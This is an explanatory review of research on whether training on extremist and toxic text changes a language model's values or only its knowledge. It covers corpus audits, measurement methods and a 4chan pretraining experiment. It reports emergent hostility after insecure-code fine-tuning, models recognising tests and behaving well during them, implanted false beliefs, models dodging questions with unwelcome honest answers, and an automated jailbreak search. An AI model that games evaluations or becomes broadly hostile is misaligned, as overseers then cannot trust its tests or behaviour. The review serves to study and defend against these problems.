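# Does exposure to extremist and toxic material change an AI system's values or only its knowledge?

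## What counts as exposure, knowledge and adopted values

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of it from the web, which includes hate speech and extremist writing. Many systems also fetch web text while they work. This exposure might change only what a model can describe, or it might also change what the model favours. Suppose a content moderator pastes in a passage from a white nationalist manifesto and asks what it argues. The model lays out the argument, explains the coded phrases and names the movement they come from. Now suppose someone asks a different model for help with an essay on housing policy, and it offers the manifesto's argument as its own view. Both models know the argument, so a quiz on its contents would not distinguish them.

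Exposure here means any contact between a model and a text. It can happen through training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or through the prompt, which does not. Exposure is instrumental when it improves a model's ability to recognise, describe or predict harmful material without making the model favour that material. Value adoption is a lasting change in what a model favours without being prompted to, across topics and in its choices. Expression on request falls between the two. A model that writes a fascist's speech at a novelist's request shows that it can write one, but this reveals little about its values.

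Some experimental evidence supports these distinctions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove unwanted manners of answering from models' weights. One test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was rude when told to be. A standard unlearning method cut the longest stretch of the original rude answers that the model could reproduce, from 0.219 to 0.042 on a normalised scale. The score for forgetting rudeness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Rudeness is very different from ideology, but the result suggests that a model can lose much of its memory for particular texts and still be able to act in the same manner.

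The distinction between expressing a value on request and expressing it by default is less clear. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 user queries that touched on ten basic human values, such as tradition and power. They ran the queries once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a given value, then compared the models' internal activity. The two conditions shared some components, but those found only in the instructed condition made the models more obedient to instructions in general, even in translation tasks. So when a prompt asks for a value, part of what looks like that value is compliance. Because some components are shared, requested and default expression are unlikely to be completely separable.

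### "Value" without inner experience

The word "value" needs a defence because it suggests a conscious subject. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to have the right dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the name "narrow dispositionalism" for versions that leave out conscious experience, and reports that even an opponent calls this the standard theory of desire. This report uses "value" in that narrow sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) take a similarly undemanding view in *Where is the Mind?*, holding that even someone who regards a model's mental states as a useful fiction still has to decide which behaviour belongs to which character.

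*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a stable pattern of output counts as a value only if it belongs to a lasting self-model, with a history and something at stake, and a change of prompt cannot replace it. Present language models may well have no values by that standard. But a model that pushed extremist politics on its users by default would do the same damage whether or not we called the pattern a value, so the looser sense is more useful for this question. It is still worth requiring that a value persist when the prompt changes.

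For measurement, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, start from the difference between two questions. "What is the current immigration rate?" asks for a fact. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" asks for a judgement, and the answer takes a stance. They define a model's value on a topic *T* as its average stance:

v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ]

Here *x* is a question on the topic, *y* is the model's answer, and *s* is the answer's stance: support, neutral or oppose. The researchers used 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify the stances. Two of them checked 100 classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

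This measures what a model says by default, which is the right place to start, but value adoption as defined above also requires that the change show up in choices and spread across topics. A single answer is weak evidence for or against adoption. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution and writes the expressed value as v = C(P, E), where *P* is the prior stored in the weights, *E* is the surrounding context and *C* is the reasoning that leads to the answer. In those terms, adoption is a change in *P*, while a hostile document in the prompt changes *E*.

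### Training stages and the Assistant character

Developers build an assistant in stages, and extremist text can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model sees the start of a document and learns to predict what comes next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected material, adds 100 billion tokens, and a further stage adds another 50 or 100 billion to let the model handle long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually with example conversations first (supervised fine-tuning) and then with comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation).

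A base model given the opening of a racist pamphlet will tend to continue it, because it is trained to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a commonly cited account of whose values such text expresses. To predict a politician's speech or a quarrel on a forum, a model has to represent the speakers' beliefs and goals, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as the speaker's values, which stay the same in formal writing at work and casual messages to friends.

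In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then works as evidence. If the Assistant gives answer *y* to input *x*, the guesses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

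The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so context can shift which one appears. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning strictly as Bayesian conditioning goes somewhat beyond the evidence, but as a rough guide the idea explains some odd results. For example, fine-tuning a model to slip security holes into code can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. On this account, this happens because a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general.

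On this view, a manifesto in the pretraining data gives the model one more character it can portray, and this is not, on its face, evidence that the Assistant is that character. Exposure would then normally be instrumental, and adoption would require something that ties the manifesto's author to the Assistant. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points out that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, its values come from whatever those fragments contain, including things no developer intended.

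Studies seem to disagree about when a model's values form. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, and the study concludes that pretraining sets the persona while post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed. But Bhatia and colleagues found that default stances shifted quickly during supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and almost all of the shift happened within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive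 stance rose by 0.15.

The two findings are compatible if one concerns what a model can express and the other what it expresses by default. A direction that can steer a model toward a trait shows that the model can express that trait, which is closer to knowledge than to adoption. Bhatia and colleagues measured the default and left the question of how much pretraining contributes to it for later work.

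Marks and colleagues say it is an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation. At the other, it has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, so interviewing the Assistant would miss whatever the model had taken on. One of their tests is hard to place on this range. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant, it wrote "heads", the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such bias across the many versions of the test, so post-training had evidently changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026)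 poses a different problem for explaining behaviour through the Assistant character, because third-person stories about humans shifted the Assistant.

### Extremist text in a training corpus

This would matter less if developers' filters already caught extremist writing. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for such writing in Dolma, an open English corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. Much of Dolma comes from widely used web collections, so other models have very probably trained on the same pages.

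They screened a random sample of 200,000 documents under three definitions of extremism. The UK government's definition centres on promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance in order to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. The researcher J.M. Berger's centres on the belief that one's own group cannot succeed without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's lists traits of extremist movements, such as authoritarianism and a readiness to let ends justify means.

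Four language models judged each document and disagreed a good deal. Under Berger's definition, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. Llama also flagged more under that definition than under a prompt combining all three, which makes no sense, and the researchers discounted it. GPT-4o mini then rechecked everything. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read ten of the surviving Gemma texts for each definition.

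| Definition | Flagged by Gemma 4 | Kept by GPT-4o mini | Extremist, of 10 read | Hate speech, of 10 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | 195 | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Berger | 301 | 176 | 2 | 4 |
| Schmid | 205 | 157 | 3 | 2 |

Ten of the 30 texts were extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six texts were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The remaining 14 were four news reports, four heated or violent texts that were not extremist, four political discussions from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not classify, one text meant to make extreme ideas sound ordinary, and one that opposed extremism. None promoted jihadism, perhaps because platforms remove that material under stricter rules.

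Since about half of the texts were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the sample contains around 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. They call this a lower bound because they had no practical way to count what the first screen missed. Dolma has roughly five billion documents outside its code section, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, it would contain hundreds of thousands of such documents. The estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's reading of 30 texts. It also includes hate speech, and counting only the extremist texts would put the rate nearer one in 3,000 or 4,000.

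These documents are also the ones that remained after filtering. *Dolma* (2024), the paper that introduced the corpus, reports that the corpus's builders ran two classifiers over the web pages, one for hate speech and one for sexual and similar content, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. In their tests, a far stricter threshold produced better models but removed 29–35% of the content, compared with 5.5–7.3% for the permissive one. They chose the permissive threshold to keep the corpus large enough.

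### Describing extremism and promoting it

One of the four news reports covers Afghan clerics who threatened violence over the release of a Christian convert. It quotes the threat without endorsing it, but Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini both classified it as extremist. Context can also be missing when a text is extremist. One of the texts that Mattheis confirmed as extremist or hateful came from an investigative archive that publishes leaked chats to expose the groups behind them. Readers of the site know why the chats were published, but the corpus contains only the chat.

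Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. For example, a person can use a slur, or mention it to object to it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on this distinction with replies that experts had written to hate speech. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of them. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the 2026 screen of Dolma had the same problem.

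The distinction matters because text that discusses harmful material is more common than text that promotes it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, separating "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it. In FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, 3.5% of pages discussed hate or violence and 0.3% promoted it, a ratio of about twelve to one. In unfiltered Common Crawl, the ratio was about six to one. The labels are unreliable in this category. On a hand-labelled test set, 27% of the pages that the method marked as promoting hate or violence did not do so, and the method missed 39% of the pages that did. Mendu and colleagues attribute these errors to pages that only report hateful statements.

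A developer who filters with such a tool will therefore remove some journalism and counterspeech along with the propaganda. Mendu and colleagues cite a warning that overly aggressive filtering may even make a model's output more toxic. Losing this material also complicates any experiment that compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, because a difference between them could come from removing endorsements of extremism or explanations of it.

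## How to test whether a model has adopted a value

Based on the definition of value adoption, researchers can check five things: whether the model expresses the value when nothing in the prompt asks for it, whether the change reaches topics absent from the training text, whether it persists in other roles and after the text has left the prompt, whether it affects choices and actions, and whether it survives a challenge. A model that merely knows the material can pass some of these checks, so no single result is conclusive. Nearly all of them also require a comparison with the same model before exposure, because every model already has leanings.

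### Default answers

The simplest test is to ask open questions that do not invite the value, sample several answers to each, and compare them with the original model's answers. The wording matters a lot, because a model could give an extreme answer merely to comply with a prompt that pushes for one. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of slanted answers about subjects such as economics and music, then probed for extreme views with two sets of 85 prompts. Many of those prompts pushed towards extreme content, so they separately reported the results for eight neutral questions, each asking what the model thought about a particular group. The original model gave no extreme answers to these, but some of the fine-tuned models did.

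A neutral answer is weaker evidence of a model's values than an extreme one. Developers often train assistants not to take sides on contested questions, so a model could answer a direct question about immigration neutrally and still favour one side when it summarises a report or orders arguments.

### Holding the vocabulary constant

Open answers need a person or another model to score them. Researchers can avoid this by inferring a model's stance from the probabilities it assigns to text. One measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. (It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.) But a model trained on manifestos will predict manifestos better whether or not it favours the views in them.

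Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, ran into this problem with text about animal welfare. They fine-tuned models on pairs of passages that differed in one feature of style, then measured perplexity on animal-welfare questions. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. When they rebuilt those passages so that both versions shared nearly all their animal-welfare words, the effects almost vanished. The original differences in perplexity had come mostly from the models learning words such as "cruelty".

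Their replacement uses 50 questions, each with two answers written in advance. One answer takes a pro-animal position, and the other acknowledges the same concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two share nearly all their topic words (an average overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical sets) and differ in length by little more than one token. The score is the difference between their length-normalised log-probabilities:

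S = (1/n_A) Σ log p(a_t | x, a_<t) − (1/n_B) Σ log p(b_t | x, b_<t)

*x* is the question, *A* is the answer that takes the stance under test, *B* is the other answer, and *n* is the number of tokens in each answer. Each token's probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. We divide by length because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. The question is how a town should respond to new arrivals. The hostile answer is "The newcomers strain housing and schools, and the town should refuse to welcome them." The welcoming answer is "The newcomers strain housing and schools, and the town should still welcome them." Suppose the original model gives the hostile answer a total log-probability of −30.4 over 16 tokens, or −1.90 per token, and the welcoming answer −24.0 over 15 tokens, or −1.60 per token. Subtracting the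 welcoming answer's per-token value from the hostile answer's gives a score of −0.30, so the model favours the welcoming answer. Now suppose two copies of the model train on different texts about immigration.

| Model (invented numbers) | Hostile answer, per token | Welcoming answer, per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.90 | −1.60 | −0.30 |
| Copy that learned the vocabulary | −1.50 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
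| Copy that adopted the stance | −1.10 | −1.50 | +0.40 |

The score changes only in the second copy. Perplexity on the hostile answer falls in both, from 6.7 to 4.5 in the first and to 3.0 in the second, so someone looking only at perplexity might conclude that both had moved towards hostility.

The method has limitations. Brazilek and Dunn note that their pro-animal answers used slightly more declarative sentences and the alternatives more concessions. If the training texts also differ in how assertive they are, a model could come to prefer blunt sentences without changing its stance. Both original models already chose the pro-animal answer on 48 of 50 items, which left little room for change in the number of wins, so the main measure is the size of the difference in likelihood between the two answers. The score also shows only which of two prewritten answers a model rates as more likely,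 which may not be what it would write itself.

### Spread to other topics

If a model trained on slanted economics answers gives slanted economics answers, it may just have learned its task. A shift on criminal justice or the environment is harder to explain that way. Graham and colleagues call the range of such shifts "breadth". A judge model gives each answer a lean score *s*, such as its position between left and right, and the shift on topic *k* is the average change over the prompts on that topic:

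Δ_k = mean over prompts p of [ s(p, fine-tuned model) − s(p, original model) ]

Each *s* is itself an average over repeated answers. The model shows breadth on the topics where Δ_k differs reliably from zero.

A second quantity, "amplification", compares training with prompting. The researchers put five question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the original model's prompt, as examples of how it should respond, and measured the shift this produced. They repeated this with five random draws of examples. Then:

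amplification_k = Δ_k (fine-tuning) − Δ_k (same kind of examples in the prompt)

If fine-tuning moves a score by 0.20 and examples in the prompt move it by 0.05 (again, invented numbers), the amplification is 0.15. The prompted shift indicates what the original model could already express when shown the pattern. But the comparison is uneven, because the prompted model saw five examples and the fine-tuned one trained on 50 to 200, four times each. Even zero amplification would not rule out adoption, because the fine-tuned model would have moved as far as the prompted one without any examples in its prompt.

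A test of breadth also needs a control topic on which values should make no difference, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. In the economics experiments, the model's answers on the control topic barely changed. In a companion experiment with false food-safety advice, they shifted by 0.59, not far below the 0.63 to 0.90 on the other topics, so much of the shift in that experiment may be a general change in tone. Researchers also choose the topics by hand, so they can miss a shift on a subject they didn't think to include.

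### Other roles and empty prompts

One way to test whether a model has adopted a value is to check for it in a new conversation, because a value that disappears there depended on the earlier conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to behave and then a task that measured the behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. On a test of conformity to a majority, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 in a shared conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate. Implicit bias was far more stable. Behaviour in the two settings correlated at 0.98, so the method can detect a disposition that does not depend on the conversation.

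Removing the context can also reveal differences between models that behave the same when it is present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to act on any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The three versions asserted a false claim equally often when it was in the prompt. When the prompt was empty, the version trained at the lowest rate returned to its original answers, while the other two kept asserting the claim.

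To test persistence across roles, a researcher can ask the exposed model to act as a travel agent and then as a maths tutor, and check whether the value appears in both. The roles should be unrelated to the value, because a model told to play a partisan will express partisan views whether or not it has adopted them. Measuring the model's behaviour is also safer than relying on its self-description. When Kocielnik and colleagues assigned models 30 different characters, the models' questionnaire answers generally became more consistent across conversations, but their behaviour did not come to match those answers.

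### Choices and actions

Models' descriptions of themselves are poor predictors of how they behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing too readily, and gave them to each model 30 times. The answers were very consistent, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies, their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.09 on average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports failed to predict the advice that models gave in social dilemmas.

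Hypothetical choices are only a partial improvement. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, point out that a model asked what it would do with a runaway trolley has no reason to think the trolley is real. They instead offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the task it picked. They randomised the order of the options and corrected for position bias, because several models strongly favoured options in one position. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a preference that a questionnaire might well miss. A researcher could use the same design to test for extremist values by offering two editing jobs, one for each side of a dispute, and seeing which the model takes and how well it does the work.

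Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have preferences it does not have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in moral dilemmas, while varying whether the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference". Allowing these answers only on the abstract questions raised the correlation between endorsed values and choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. Allowing them on the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because they so often declined to choose. A study of value adoption should therefore report how often the model declined to choose, since a change from "depends" to a firm choice might itself be an effect of exposure.

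### Challenge and belief depth

The most thorough work on whether a model holds what it says concerns facts rather than values. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for measuring what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They assess whether the claim generalises to related tasks, whether it withstands scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally as it does genuine knowledge.

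One of their false claims was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test generalisation, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. For the internal comparison, they used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

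Researchers implanted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways. Direct edits to the weights worked poorly throughout. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the claims in its work, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, all written as though the claim were true, produced beliefs that generalised and survived most challenges. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it.

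The internal measure was the least decisive. Slocum and colleagues report that ordinary truth probes mostly classified prompted claims as true, even though the model abandoned those claims when challenged. Stricter probes, trained to identify implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning.

The main result fits the distinction between exposure through a prompt and through training, but it does not show that values behave like facts. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. Tests of generalisation and robustness apply fairly naturally to values, since a value should affect tasks that never mention it and should persist when someone objects to it. A truth probe applies less well, because hostility to a group is not true or false in the way a claim about an oven temperature is.

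A challenge also needs controls, because models back down from true statements too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned a Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They had it state something the figure believed, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model almost always kept to the character's identity when asked who it was, but it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. When the statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time, so it still backed down in about a third of cases. A more intensive method of character training raised the rate for false beliefs to 62%.

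Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and had developed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The model defended false statements, many of them harmful, 56% of the time and true ones 35% of the time. The comparison with true statements matters because the 56% alone could reflect a general tendency to defend any statement.

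Another sign of belief is whether a model states a claim without attributing it to a source. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when the original Qwen model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always said where the claim came from. They counted these answers as failures to believe the claim. When they then rewarded a model for using the claim without naming its source, attributions became rarer. But as they acknowledge, this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. Once developers train against a measure like this, it can't show much about belief.

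### Role-play, slanted judges and models that notice tests

Critics argue that questionnaires record a performance. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, separates two versions of this objection. In the first, the wording of a question suggests a role and the model temporarily takes it on, much as people in psychology experiments sometimes act as they think the experimenter expects. The second follows from the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is itself a character. This version does little to weaken questionnaires as a test of value adoption, which concerns that character's defaults.

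*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that standard questionnaires contain cues that let a model recognise the trait being tested and give the socially desirable answer. It proposes instead measuring the probability the model assigns to different replies to realistic user queries. Open-ended tasks, separate conversations and follow-up challenges also help, since a role suggested by a question is less likely to last through all of them.

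Most studies of default behaviour and breadth use a judge model to score the answers, and that model may have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different parts of the political spectrum and tested them on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced reply. The judges clearly separated the three replies but did not put the balanced one exactly in the centre. *Poli-Bias* (2026), on international conflicts, also reports checks with a second judge from another developer, hidden country names and a comparison with human ratings. None of these checks overturned its main conclusions.

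Another defence is to measure only changes, on the assumption that a judge's slant stays the same before and after. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach with three judges. They agreed closely on the models' initial leanings (rank correlations of at least 0.91) but less on how far the models moved when users stated an identity and an opinion (0.38 to 0.76). Even when judges agree, they may be wrong. On one of Contreras's five traits, roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, the models' self-descriptions correlated with judge models' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. The sample was small (25 models), but the gap suggests that judges may share a bias with the models they score.

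The surest control is to score answers without a judge. Graham and colleagues repeated their breadth test with two-option questions that a program could score by matching letters, and they found the same pattern across topics. The vocabulary-matched score doesn't require a judge either, although people still have to decide which answer expresses which stance.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Comparing it with the original model does not help, because if both recognise the test and give the approved answer, their answers will not differ, whatever the exposed model favours. One proposed control is to make the model believe it is not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger tried this by putting claims about the model's situation in the marked part of the prompt, but the results were not clearly better than with the same words in an ordinary system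 prompt. They also could not tell whether the model believed the claims or went along with them. Their models had at most 27 billion parameters, and they expect more capable ones to be better at noticing that such a claim conflicts with what they know. For now, it is more practical to look for a value in work that does not resemble a test of values, as the smart-oven task did for a belief about cakes.

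## Training a model from scratch on toxic text

Most tests of value adoption compare a model before and after exposure. A model exposed during pretraining has no earlier version to compare with, so researchers instead compare several models trained from scratch on different mixtures of text. Because this is expensive, the models are small, usually between one and two billion parameters. Nearly all of these studies concern toxicity, meaning language that a classifier scores as rude, hateful or threatening, and very few measure political views.

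### What toxicity filters remove from a model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to measure how common decisions about pretraining data affect a model. To test toxicity filters, they scored every document in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with Perspective API. This classifier rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. They removed the documents that scored above a cutoff, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with other cutoffs. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

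Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at identifying toxic language. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before the identification test, but this did not fully make up for what pretraining had left out. Models trained with the inverse filter identified toxic language best on every dataset.

Filtering out toxic text also lowered scores on question answering unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the training data and lowered scores by 2.7% on average. Some of that loss may come from having less data, as Longpre and colleagues point out, but probably not all of it, because scores rose by 1.7% when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and fell by 0.7% when a toxicity filter removed only 5%.

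"Toxic" text in these results includes offensive language of every kind, and hate speech is only a part of it. In the Pile, another large training corpus, books were the most toxic source because novels contain swearing and sex. Leaving books out made models less likely to produce toxic text and slightly worse at identifying it.

Toxic text therefore taught the models both to recognise toxicity and to produce it. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output straight after pretraining, which leaves open whether later training could stop the models producing toxic text while preserving their ability to recognise it.

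### Why rare concepts are hard to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from evidence that alignment training bypasses a model's toxic mechanisms without removing them. They reasoned that if the knowledge stays anyway, it might be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can suppress it without damaging anything else.

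The argument depends on how models store concepts. A model seems to represent many features of text as directions in its internal activity. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medical language, pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb its medical writing. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

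E_i = max over j ≠ i of | v_i · v_j |

Here *v_i* is a unit vector in the feature's direction, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere. Pushing a model along one moves it backwards along the other.

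Take three features in a plane. If their lines are evenly spaced, at 60° to each other, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. Now rotate two of the lines until they are 20° apart, with the third at 80° to both. The third feature's entanglement drops to 0.17, and that of the other two rises to 0.94. Room is limited, so one feature becomes easier to isolate at the expense of others. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, when *N* is larger than *M*, the largest entanglement can never be lower than

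√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) ]

To see how the amount of data affects this, the researchers built a transformer with only four internal dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three Markov chains, simple random processes where each symbol sets the odds for the next. Each chain contributed four features, making 12 in all, so the bound is 0.43. They then varied one chain's share of the training data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the others, whose entanglement averaged around 0.8. As its share grew, its features' entanglement fell sharply towards that average.

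Toxicity in a filtered corpus might be like the rare chain. But nobody can count the features in a real language model, so Li and colleagues relied on indirect evidence from probes for the larger models.

### The 4chan experiment

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum. The posts come from a published collection covering 3.5 years of the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is known for racism and far-right politics. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25% across the mixtures, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers kept the amount of clean C4 text constant, so adding posts increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

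General ability hardly changed with the share of 4chan data in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models compared at the same number of training tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these are weak models. But the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as that share rose, as measured on ToxiGen, a set of benign and hateful statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people.

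Probes gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and the method they tried next depends on those heads.

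Inference-time intervention shifts the activity of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes, without changing its weights. The researchers applied it to 30 heads at three strengths and compared it with a prompt asking for respectful text and with two kinds of ordinary post-training. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts, one from ToxiGen and one from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. It also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse prediction.

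| Treatment | Clean model: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
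| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data. Above 10% it rose again but stayed below the clean model's level.

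The lowest toxicity scores in the table somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because strong steering also reduced the exposed model's general ability. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity (from about 14 to 25). It is fairer to compare models that lost a similar amount of general ability. The exposed model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering have almost the same loss. Of these two, the exposed model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the exposed model is clearly less toxic on both.

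Preference optimisation gives the most convincing result, because it resembles what developers do and degraded the two models about equally. Supervised fine-tuning left little difference between them, although it did erase the exposed model's initial disadvantage. So the effect appears with more than one steering method, but its size varies greatly with the method.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods that label the toxicity of the pretraining text and then ask the model for non-toxic writing. These methods brought ToxiGen scores down to 22.0 and 19.0, close to the exposed model under weak steering, but left RealToxicityPrompts scores at 28.3 and 30.1.

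Finally, they ran an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the exposed one. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

### Informed or converted?

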